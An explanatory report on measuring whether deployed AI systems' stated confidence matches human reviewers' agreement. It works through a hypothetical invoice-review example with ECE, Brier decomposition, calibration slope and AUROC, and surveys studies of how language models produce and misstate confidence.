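# Checking an AI system's stated confidence against human agreement after deployment

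## What is compared, and how the mismatch is measured

Many AI systems in daily use attach a confidence to each recommendation they issue. A bookkeeping system files a payment under travel expenses at 92 percent; a hospital model puts a patient's risk of malnutrition at 30 percent. Calibration is the property that such figures hold up as frequencies: of all the recommendations issued at 80 percent confidence, 80 percent turn out to be right. After deployment, though, an operator seldom knows which recommendations were right. What it has is the verdicts of the people who review some of them, and so it tests a slightly different property:

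P(agree | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p

In other words, reviewers agree with a share p of the recommendations that carry confidence p. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave the same definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, but used correctness instead of agreement. The difference matters because reviewers make mistakes, so their agreement only estimates correctness. Guo and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can compute the left-hand side exactly from a finite number of cases, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few cases share the same value. Most practical methods therefore group cases with similar confidence or fit a curve through them.

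Operators often use stated confidence to decide which recommendations skip human review, so an overstated figure lets errors through unreviewed. There is no settled way to check whether stated confidence is accurate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring AI after deployment as "nascent".

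NIST AI 800-4, a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants. Several of the difficulties it lists bear directly on calibration. Participants asked how to set a performance baseline and how large a deviation should trigger action. Reference answers for judging a system's output arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist, and logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure. One participant called measuring and recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". These are practitioners' opinions taken from workshop notes, not a count of what operators do, so they show that practitioners see a problem but not how widespread it is.

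### A month of invoices

A hypothetical company uses an AI assistant that reads incoming invoices and recommends paying or refusing each one. In a month it issues 10,000 recommendations. The operator sorts them into four confidence bands, and reviewers check 100 from each.

| Confidence band | Mean stated confidence | Issued | Reviewed | Agreement rate | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
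| 95–100% | 97% | 6,000 | 100 | 93% | +4 points |
| 85–94% | 90% | 2,500 | 100 | 84% | +6 points |
| 70–84% | 78% | 1,000 | 100 | 76% | +2 points |
| 50–69% | 60% | 500 | 100 | 66% | −6 points |

No band lies below 50 percent because the assistant has only two possible recommendations. If it gave "pay" a 40 percent chance of being right, it would recommend refusing. The calibration gap is mean stated confidence minus agreement rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. With 100 verdicts in a band, luck could move each agreement rate by several points, and the calculations here don't adjust for this.

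The gap in the top band is four points. On 6,000 invoices, 97 percent confidence implies 180 wrong recommendations, while 93 percent agreement implies 420 that a reviewer would reject. If the company lets this band skip review, it accepts more than twice the errors it planned for. The −6 in the bottom band instead means wasted reviewer time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models that hand hard cases on to slower systems, explains that overconfident models fail silently on hard cases, while underconfident ones waste expensive capacity on easy ones.

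A reliability diagram plots the table's mean stated confidence on the horizontal axis and its agreement rate on the vertical axis, with a diagonal marking perfect calibration. The assistant's four points are (97, 93), (90, 84), (78, 76) and (60, 66). The first three lie below the diagonal and the last lies above it, each at a vertical distance equal to its gap, so a line through the points is flatter than the diagonal. When Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams in 2017, a small image classifier of 1990s design lay close to the diagonal, while a much deeper modern network was more accurate but far more confident than its accuracy justified.

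The diagram doesn't show how many invoices each point covers. The gap of +6 covers 2,500 invoices and the gap of −6 only 500, yet the two points are equally far from the line. Guo and colleagues printed a histogram of the confidences above each diagram for comparison, and operators would benefit from doing the same.

### Averages over the bands

To follow calibration from month to month, an operator wants a single figure. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the one that machine-learning papers report most readily:

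ECE = sum over bands of (band's share of cases) × |mean stated confidence − agreement rate|

For the invoices, this comes to 0.60 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 4.4 points, or 0.044. Each band is weighted by its share of the recommendations issued rather than those reviewed, because the company checked 100 per band regardless of the band's size. Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, for uses in which the worst case matters more than the average. For the invoices, it is 6 points.

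ECE drops the sign of each gap, so it cannot show the direction of the error. The signed average gap does show it. This is mean confidence over all 10,000 cases minus the overall agreement rate, or 91.5 − 87.7 = +3.8 points. Medical statisticians call this comparison calibration-in-the-large, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, rank it as the least strict of four tests. The signed gap is more sensitive to weighting than ECE. Averaged over the 400 reviewed cases without reweighting, it would be only +1.5 points, because the review drew as many cases from the small underconfident band as from the large overconfident one.

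Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in a signed average. Suppose another assistant issues half its recommendations at 95 percent confidence, with 90 percent agreement, and half at 75 percent, with 80 percent agreement. Its signed average gap is zero, but its ECE is 5 points. A company that relied on the signed average and let the 95 percent recommendations skip review would get 10 errors per hundred instead of the 5 it expected.

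### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bands. The operator codes each verdict as 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, squares the difference between that number and the stated confidence, and averages the squares. If the stated confidence is 97 percent, a recommendation contributes 0.03² = 0.0009 when the reviewer accepts it and 0.97² = 0.9409 when the reviewer rejects it. A lower score is better. Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 for weather forecasts.

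Its attraction is that shading a probability up or down does not pay. If reviewers agree with a share a of some group of cases and the system states c for all of them, the average score works out as

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals a. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. In the 85–94 percent band, the two terms are 0.0036 and 0.1344, which add up to 0.138. Treating each case as having its band's mean confidence gives scores of 0.067, 0.138, 0.183 and 0.228 for the four bands, and a volume-weighted average of 0.104.

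On its own that figure is hard to read. It becomes more useful when split:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty
0.1042 = 0.0021 − 0.0058 + 0.1079

Reliability is the average of the squared calibration gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the bands' agreement rates lie from the overall rate of 87.7 percent. A high value is good because it means the stated confidence separates cases into groups with different agreement rates. Uncertainty is 0.877 × 0.123, the score of a system that stated the overall agreement rate every time. Variation in confidence within a band adds small further terms, which this calculation omits because it uses band means.

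Almost all of the assistant's Brier score comes from the uncertainty term. If the company corrected every band perfectly, the score would fall only from 0.104 to 0.102, even though the top band now has twice as many errors as its stated confidence implies. If next month's invoices are harder and the overall agreement rate drops to 80 percent, the uncertainty term will rise to 0.16, and the score will look much worse even if every stated confidence is exact. An operator that charts the Brier score by month should therefore chart its reliability term beside it.

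### Intercept and slope

Medical researchers usually describe miscalibration by its shape, with two numbers from a logistic regression. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* sets out the usual form, here with agreement as the result:

log-odds of agreement = α + β × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50 percent, about 2.2 at 90 percent and about 3.5 at 97 percent. Perfect calibration gives an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A slope below 1 means the stated figures are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes a model like this, which might predict a near-certain complication in a group where 75 percent of patients have one, and almost no risk in a group where 25 percent do. A slope above 1 means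 the figures are not extreme enough.

When each band is weighted by its volume, the invoice data give a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of 0.33. The fitted curve maps a stated 97 percent to 93, 90 to 85, 78 to 76 and 60 to 64. It crosses the diagonal at about 71 percent, and the assistant is overconfident above that point and underconfident below it. The slope and intercept therefore reproduce the pattern of the four gaps, including the change of sign.

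When the regression estimates the slope and intercept together, the intercept α is the log-odds of agreement at a stated confidence of 50 percent, which lies at the very edge of the invoice data. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification* reads a negative α as overprediction and a positive one as underprediction, but the assistant's α of 0.33 does not mean it is underconfident overall. Its average gap of +3.8 points shows that it is overconfident. To measure this average tendency, the operator fixes the slope at 1 and estimates the intercept alone, which gives −0.47, indicating overconfidence. The two intercepts have the same interpretation only when the slope is near 1, so an operator should always record which one it computed.

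In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) applied these measures to a model that screens patients at five New York hospitals. They compared its predictions for almost 50,000 admissions with registered dietitians' formal assessments. The intercept of −1.17 means the model overstated risk on average, and the slope of 1.37 means its estimates were not spread widely enough. A correction that shifted only the average left the slope at 1.37 and moved the intercept to +0.36. This positive intercept is probably the artefact just described, since fewer than a quarter of these patients were malnourished and a 50 percent risk is far from the typical case. By the usual rule, it would mean that the corrected model understated risk.

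Van Calster and colleagues warn that a calibration curve can stray well off the diagonal even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1, because two parameters cannot capture every bend in the curve. The slope alone is even less informative, since a system whose confidences are all too high by the same amount in log-odds has a slope of exactly 1. Yet Stevens and Poppe, in a conference abstract printed in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* (2018), found that 30 of 40 papers that used the slope explicitly treated it as a measure of calibration.

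### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the invoice company replaced the assistant's confidence with a label that read 87.7 percent on every recommendation. Reviewers agree with 87.7 percent of recommendations, so the label is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which invoices to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

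The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which medical papers also call the c-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen recommendation the reviewer accepted had higher confidence than a randomly chosen one the reviewer rejected, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

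| Measure | The assistant as it is | 87.7% on every invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Signed average gap | +3.8 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0.044 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.104 | 0.108 |
| AUROC (cases tied within bands) | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The constant label does better in the first two rows, and only the last two show that the assistant's confidence carries information. If the company lets the 6,000 invoices with the highest confidence skip review, reviewers would have rejected 7 percent of them. With a constant label, the company could only pick 6,000 at random, and reviewers would have rejected 12.3 percent.

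Good ranking does not make up for bad calibration either. An assistant that stated 60 percent whenever it was right and 55 percent whenever it was wrong would have an AUROC of 1 but badly calibrated probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues report a real example from a validation of two heart-disease risk models on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher AUROC overstated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20 percent, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other selected 206.

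Improving one property can leave the other unchanged. When Wang and colleagues trained a language model with a reward for accurate confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its answers among a few confidence values it used often, which made its confidence accurate on average but no better at distinguishing correct answers from mistakes. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, found a similar result in a deployed product, the bookkeeping system of their employer, Docyt. The system's own confidence predicted reviewers' corrections with an AUROC of 0.662. Recalibration, which converts stated values into more accurate ones, corrected the probabilities but raised the AUROC only to 0.672. A separate model that they trained on logged features of each prediction reached an AUROC of 0.845, with an ECE of 0.037.

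Sinha and Pandey then compared how well the two signals choose which fifth of transactions people should check. Choosing by the system's own confidence left 36.3 percent of the real corrections in the unchecked remainder, compared with 29.1 percent for the new model. Ranking explains the difference better than calibration, which Sinha and Pandey credit, because picking the lowest fifth uses only the order of the cases, and rescaling the confidences leaves that order essentially unchanged. Calibration matters when an operator sets a threshold such as "skip review above 95 percent" and expects the error rate that the number implies.

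Two systems with similar expected calibration error (ECE) can differ considerably in use. *Beveridge* (2026) presents a family of decision models and tests them on its own benchmark. Two of the models have ECEs of 0.029 and 0.032 and overall accuracies of 93.0 and 91.9 percent. Per 1,000 questions, the first model gives 869 answers with confidence of at least 0.8, about 10 of them wrong, and the second gives 897, about 45 of them wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on reviewers' workload. Two AI agents that audit clinical records were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. For agent and reviewers together to reach 76 percent accuracy, reviewers had to check 39.2 percent of the first agent's cases and 29.6 percent of the second's. The agents' accuracy does not explain this difference, so the second agent's confidence was presumably a better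 guide to its errors.

### Errors that disappear in the total

Every figure in the invoice table is an average over a band, and a band can contain errors in both directions. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) describes an image classifier whose average calibration error was only 2.15 points for confidences between 0.9 and 1.0. Its accuracy was 50 percent between 0.90 and 0.91, and below 73 percent over the whole range from 0.90 to 0.96. These errors had little effect on the average because most cases in the band had confidences above 0.98, where the classifier did well.

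The invoice assistant's top band can have the same problem, since 6,000 of the 10,000 recommendations fall between 95 and 100 percent. Narrower bands help to a point, but each holds fewer reviewed cases, so its agreement rate is less certain. The usual alternative is to set the boundaries so that each band holds a similar number of cases, which makes the bands narrowest where cases are most concentrated. Neither method works when many cases share one confidence value, because no boundary can separate them. *Beveridge* reports that general-purpose language models gave the same maximum confidence to between 23 and 67 percent of their answers.

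Opposite gaps in different groups of cases can also cancel out within a band. Suppose half of the 1,000 invoices in the 70–84 percent band come from the company's retail customers and half from its construction customers. Reviewers agree with 90 percent of the recommendations for retailers and 62 percent of those for construction firms. Agreement for the whole band is 76 percent, which leaves a small gap of +2, but the gap is −12 for retailers and +16 for construction firms. None of the measures so far reveals this difference when computed on the pooled cases, because ECE uses band totals, the Brier score combines the two groups, and the regression fits a single curve to both.

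Language models seem especially prone to looking calibrated on pooled results when they are not, because their confidence often varies less than the difficulty of their tasks. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested models that recommend products from a catalogue. Their confidence stayed within a range of 19 points, while the rate at which the recommended items were in the catalogue varied by a factor of 2.6. Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident therefore depended largely on the catalogue, and pooling results from an easy catalogue and a hard one can make the model look calibrated on both.

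A pooled figure can mislead even when the errors in each group have the same sign. In the hospital study, the overall intercept of −1.17 combined −0.88 for men with −1.49 for women, so the model overstated risk for both, but considerably more for women. Its calibration also differed between Black and White patients, which a check of discrimination alone would have missed because the model ranked patients in both groups about equally well.

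How finely to divide the cases is a matter of judgement. The highest level in Van Calster and colleagues' hierarchy is strong calibration, in which the stated risk is right for every possible combination of characteristics, and they call that goal utopian. If the cases are divided finely enough, every group contains only a handful of reviews. An operator can still name in advance the few groupings that matter to it, such as customer type, invoice size or language, and compute the gaps for each.

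### What to record for each case

The operator can do these calculations only if it stored the right data at the time. For each reviewed recommendation, it needs the confidence as issued, the model and prompt versions, the type of case, the reviewer, the verdict, and whether the reviewer saw the recommendation before giving the verdict. It also needs the confidence, versions, and type of case for unreviewed recommendations, so that it can weight the reviewed sample to represent all recommendations.

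The comparison uses confidence "as issued" because software can change stored values. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small example from its author's own annotation tool, which assigned a confidence of 1.0 to every label it imported from files in an older format. Nothing crashed, and every old label now looked maximally certain. In the invoice log, such a default would put cases of every difficulty into the top confidence band and show up as overconfidence that the assistant never had, so a missing confidence should be left missing. Rounding the original figure or overwriting it with a recalibrated one does milder damage.

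Recording versions and case types helps the operator explain changes in the agreement rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises storing the threshold and grader version in use with each reviewed sample, so that an operator can trace a shift in the rates to a new model, a different mix of cases or a revised scoring rule. If agreement in the 85–94 percent band falls from 84 to 78 percent in the month when the company both edits its prompt and takes on construction firms, the operator can separate the two causes only by using the version and case-type fields. Recording the reviewer's identity helps in the same way, because a rate pooled over strict and lenient reviewers changes whenever the mix of reviewers changes.

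A reviewer can agree with only part of a prediction. In Sinha and Pandey's bookkeeping system, each prediction has several fields, including the transaction type, vendor and account, and a reviewer can correct one and leave the others. Whether that counts as disagreement depends on what the stated confidence referred to. If the log records the reviewer's actual changes, the operator can classify the case later and reclassify it if the definition of disagreement changes. "Cannot tell" needs its own code, because counting it as either agreement or disagreement shifts the agreement rate.

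Finally, "agree" can mean that a reviewer reached the same answer independently or that they accepted the assistant's answer after seeing it. Bookkeepers in that system saw the proposed category before confirming or correcting it, and they confirmed 71 percent of proposals unchanged. A reviewer judges independently if they work from the invoice alone and the operator compares their answer with the assistant's afterwards. A reviewer who clicks "confirm" under a recommendation marked 97 percent may also have judged independently, or may have deferred to the confidence figure whose accuracy the company is trying to test.

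## Where the stated confidence comes from

The invoice assistant's 97 percent could be calculated in any of four ways, and a company that buys such a system may not know which one its vendor chose. The method determines how much access to the model the operator needs and what errors to expect in the bands.

### A classifier's output score

A classifier model sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. It computes a raw score for every category, then applies the softmax function, which raises e to each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1. If an invoice gets a raw score of 3.5 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse", the confidence in "pay" is 33.1/(33.1 + 1), or 97 percent.

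An operator that runs its own classifier can read these numbers directly, while a customer gets them only if the vendor passes them on. The numbers tend to be too high. Training rewards the classifier for moving more probability to the right category, so the raw scores can keep growing even after it sorts its training cases correctly. New cases then get the same high scores, but the classifier gets more of them wrong. Guo and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in deep networks. The softmax also divides all the probability among the available categories, even when none of them fits. A delivery note uploaded by mistake still receives a confidence for "pay" and one for "refuse", and these can be 97% and 3%.

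### The probability of the answer tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the assistant has to answer "pay" or "refuse", the operator can read the probabilities of both words at the start of the answer. Suppose they are 45 percent for "pay" and 5 percent for "refuse", with the remaining 50 percent spread over other first words such as "The" or "Based". The raw confidence in "pay" is 45 percent. Dividing 45 by 50, the total for the two permitted answers, gives 90 percent.

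Researchers use the same name for both figures, but the two can produce very different ECEs. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed ECE both ways for five small open models, on five benchmarks with five prompt wordings each. The two results differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the raw figure gave an ECE of 0.891 and the rescaled one 0.066. An operator comparing two systems should therefore check that both vendors use the same definition.

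Many commercial models return no token probabilities, or only some of them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from GPT-4o and none from o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. They also found that when a model writes out its reasoning first and ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the token C becomes almost certain at the answer position, however weak the reasoning was. Better access would not solve this problem, because the probability then measures whether the answer fits the preceding text. That is of little use to an operator who wants to know whether to pay the invoice.

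### Verbalized confidence

The simplest method is to add a line to the prompt asking the model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer is correct. A program then extracts the number from the reply. This needs no access beyond the text and works with any language model. But the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its text, and only training can make that number match how often the model is right.

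Sometimes a model's reply contains no readable confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that, with one paraphrase of the prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct produced a readable confidence only 0.2, 0.6 and 4.6 percent of the time on three of the five benchmarks. Under most other wordings the same model usually succeeded, so an average over all wordings would have hidden the failure. Dropping unreadable replies can also distort the calibration figures. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored each one as a random guess at 25 percent confidence on a four-option question, because leaving them out would have made models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. In an invoice log, where missing confidences are left blank, the operator can send those cases to a reviewer and report the share of blanks beside the calibration table.

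### Repeated samples and trained predictors

A language model usually chooses its tokens with some randomness, so the operator can run the assistant ten times on one invoice and count the answers. If nine runs return "pay", the confidence is 90 percent. This method also needs only the text, but it costs ten times as much to run. With two possible answers, the majority's share can take only six values, from 50 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

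The method fails when the model repeats its mistake. If the assistant cannot see past payments, it may recommend paying a duplicate invoice in all ten runs. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On hard reasoning questions, the methods separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, and drawing more samples did not help, although the same methods worked on easy short-answer questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a much better result, an AUROC of 0.999 from ten samples, for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. But that score counts how many of the ten answers were correct, and an operator without an answer key can count only how many agree with one another.

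Hayes and colleagues instead trained a second model, also named Pinocchio, to predict whether the first model's answer is right. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Pinocchio reads the question and the answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct, all in one pass. The operator doesn't need access to the answering model's internals, but training requires graded answers.

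On 1,953 answers held back from training, Pinocchio reached an AUROC of 0.863, against 0.610 for verbalized confidence. Its AUROC fell to 0.813 when it was not given the benchmark and model that each answer came from. Its probabilities were less accurate than its ranking. Its ECE of 0.107 was far below the 0.299 of raw verbalized confidence, but recalibration reduced the ECE of verbalized confidence to 0.009. On four open models not seen in training, Pinocchio's ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30, and refitting on 100 labelled answers reduced the average from 0.259 to 0.058. A company could use such a predictor to order its invoices for review, but it would need to check the percentages against its own cases before trusting them.

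### Which question the figure answers

A prompt that asks for "the probability that your answer is correct" requests an answer to "am I right?". The invoice table compares that answer with reviewers' verdicts, which settle a different question, "would a reviewer agree?". If the assistant is right with probability p, and reviewers accept a share s of its right recommendations and a share w of its wrong ones, then

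P(agree) = p × s + (1 − p) × w

Suppose recommendations in the top band are right exactly 97 percent of the time, as stated, and reviewers accept 95 percent of right recommendations and 30 percent of wrong ones. Reviewers would then agree with about 93 percent of the recommendations (0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.30), which is the rate in the table, and the gap of +4 points would come entirely from their errors. Lowering the stated confidence to 93 percent would predict their verdicts better, but it would be a less accurate estimate of whether the invoice should be paid.

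Some systems estimate how likely a reviewer is to agree with their output. Such an estimate can come from a predictor that learns from reviewers' corrections, like the one Sinha and Pandey built for their bookkeeping system. Developers can also ask a model for it directly, as a study of patients' lines of therapy did for clinicians' agreement, or have a model imitate several human annotators, as the Simulated Annotators method does. Reviewers' verdicts are the right test for these estimates. Testing them against later outcomes, such as suppliers' successful appeals, would show a gap even if they predicted the verdicts perfectly. Outcomes are the right test when the stated confidence is an estimate of whether the system is correct, and an operator that has only verdicts should treat the gap between that confidence and reviewers' agreement as a mixture of the system's errors and the reviewers'.

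A prompt can also lead a model to answer some third question. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* compared verbalized confidence with whether each recommended item existed in the catalogue. Mistral Large, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each recommended ten items to about 300 users per catalogue, across three catalogues.

| Catalogue | Recommended items that existed | Direction of error |
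|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 97–99% | All four models underconfident |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 61–88% | Three underconfident, GPT-OSS-120B overconfident |
| Amazon (toys) | 39–51% | All four overconfident, by 24 to 43 points |

Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident depended on the catalogue, because its stated confidence stayed about the same across catalogues, at about 85 percent for Mistral Large and 73 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model judged which items existed, and on the toys it disagreed with a human annotator on about a fifth of the items checked. But it wrongly accepted almost as many items as it wrongly rejected, so its errors cannot explain gaps of this size.

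According to the paper, the prompt elicited a rating of how good each recommendation was, not a probability that the item existed. This is plausible, but the follow-up test supports it only weakly. On the Yelp data, a prompt that referred to the catalogue raised Llama's mean confidence from 75 to 86 percent and lowered Claude's from 67 to 53 percent. The share of recommended items that existed rose for both models, so Claude's stated confidence became less accurate. Wording clearly affects stated confidence, but referring to the catalogue did not reliably make it more accurate, so an operator that rewords its confidence question has to test the new version on reviewed cases.

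### How well current models do

Confidence Bench, published in July 2026, tests models' verbalized confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions are split equally among spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of a particular word from a well-known text, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave the questions three times to 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 families. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

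Guessing at random and stating 25 percent every time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. This comparison mixes accuracy with confidence, since the guesser is right only a quarter of the time. A stricter baseline is to give every answer a confidence equal to the model's own accuracy, a, which scores a(1 − a). Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76 percent of the time, so its baseline is 0.182. It scored 0.103, which shows that its stated confidence carried a good deal of information. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.213 against a baseline of 0.212, so an operator would have lost nothing by replacing its stated confidence with a fixed 69 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than their baselines, and the other two of the five did better than theirs.

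Newer models were not always better, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows. Not every model was overconfident, either; Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. The benchmark is small and deliberately odd, so its results are weak evidence of how these models would do on invoices.

Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on average in a preregistered study, meaning that they committed to their analysis before running it. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025:

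- five reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4
- six chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and Llama 3.1 in two sizes

Across six sets of questions, mean confidence was 88 percent and accuracy was 79 percent. These averages combine overconfidence and underconfidence. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86 percent, but its accuracy was 36 percent. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, its stated confidence was 79 percent and its accuracy was 93 percent.

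These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model gets a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For the 1-year range, the models stated 34 percent on average when the actual figure was 10 percent. For the 20-year range, they stated 81 percent when it was 92 percent. Their confidence rose as the task became easier, but not by enough. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Stated confidence tracked the actual probability much more closely in reasoning models, with an average correlation of 0.94, than in chat models, with 0.48.

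Some models had probably seen the life tables in training, but the effect remained when Michael and colleagues excluded answers that showed signs of this. The logic result is less secure because they kept only the 86 of 230 puzzles for which every model gave a usable reply. The invoice assistant showed the same pattern with its retail and construction customers in the 70–84 percent band. An operator that knows which invoices are hard should check those first for overconfidence.

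The largest gaps in these studies come from small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared verbalized with token confidence in Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, accuracy was between 16 and 29 percent. Verbalized confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than token confidence on the same questions. On the four easier benchmarks, neither method was consistently better calibrated. Token confidence is therefore safer for small models on hard questions. This does not apply to frontier models, whose verbalized confidence is much better in the results above and whose token probabilities are often unavailable.

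### Inferring confidence from behaviour

Some AI agents state no confidence and either act on a case or escalate it to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) inferred such a model's confidence from how often it escalates. They gave each model the accuracy of a simple rule for the case at hand, for example that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied this figure to plot escalation rate against accuracy, then withheld it and measured the escalation rate again. If a model escalates 30 percent of cases without the figure, and escalated 30 percent when the given accuracy was 85 percent, its inferred estimate of its own accuracy is 85 percent.

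They applied this to eight models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, Qwen3.5 at 9 and 397 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, and Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Small 24B. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an estimate of 80 percent and an accuracy of 78 percent, but its estimate was up to 38 points too low on loan applications and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. "Accuracy" here mostly means agreement with people, because the correct answers are lenders' decisions, crowd workers' labels and viewers' film ratings. Only the hotel bookings, which guests kept or cancelled, have an outcome in this report's sense.

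An operator can use the method to find which types of case to worry about, but not to measure confidence in a single case. The method also assumes that a model treats its own unstated estimate like a figure in the prompt, which nobody has shown. A raw escalation rate can't replace the method because it depends on the model's caution as well as its confidence. For example, GPT-5-mini acted on most cases when the accuracy given in the prompt was above about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano needed about 91 percent.

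### The accuracy signal inside the model

A model's verbalized confidence can be poor even when other measurements of the same model predict its errors fairly well. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for an explanation inside three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a linear probe, a set of weights chosen so that the weighted sum of the activations predicts some quantity. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the prediction rises as the activations move in that direction.

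Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to predict how often the model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it verbalized. Both probes worked, and in Qwen2.5-7B the first one's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. But the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). A change in the activations that raises the accuracy probe's prediction therefore does not necessarily raise the confidence the model writes down.

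The angle alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because two randomly chosen directions in so large a space are usually nearly perpendicular, and the two predictions would still rise and fall together if activations varied along both directions at once. Miao and Ungar's interventions are stronger evidence. They computed a confidence direction from the difference between high- and low-confidence responses and added multiples of it to Mistral-7B's activations. Depending on the multiple, the model's mean stated confidence on mathematics questions ranged from 23 to 99 percent. When they chose the multiple for each question so that the stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's estimate, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033. The models therefore contained usable information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect. Cacioli found the same in Gemma 3 4B, where a probe reached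 an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence.

This correction requires access to the model's activations, but the study's other finding is easier to act on. When Miao and Ungar asked for the solution and the rating in one prompt, the accuracy and confidence directions in Qwen2.5-7B pointed partly opposite ways, with a cosine as low as −0.63. When they asked for the rating alone, the cosine reached +0.26. They attribute the difference to interference from the problem-solving, although their combined prompt requested the rating before the solution. An operator could test whether asking for confidence in a separate call helps. Miao and Ungar leave open whether it would in bigger models, but there is little reason to expect a large effect there, since Claude Opus 4.6 achieved its good Brier score while giving its answer and confidence together.

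### Why values bunch near the top, and how to set the bands

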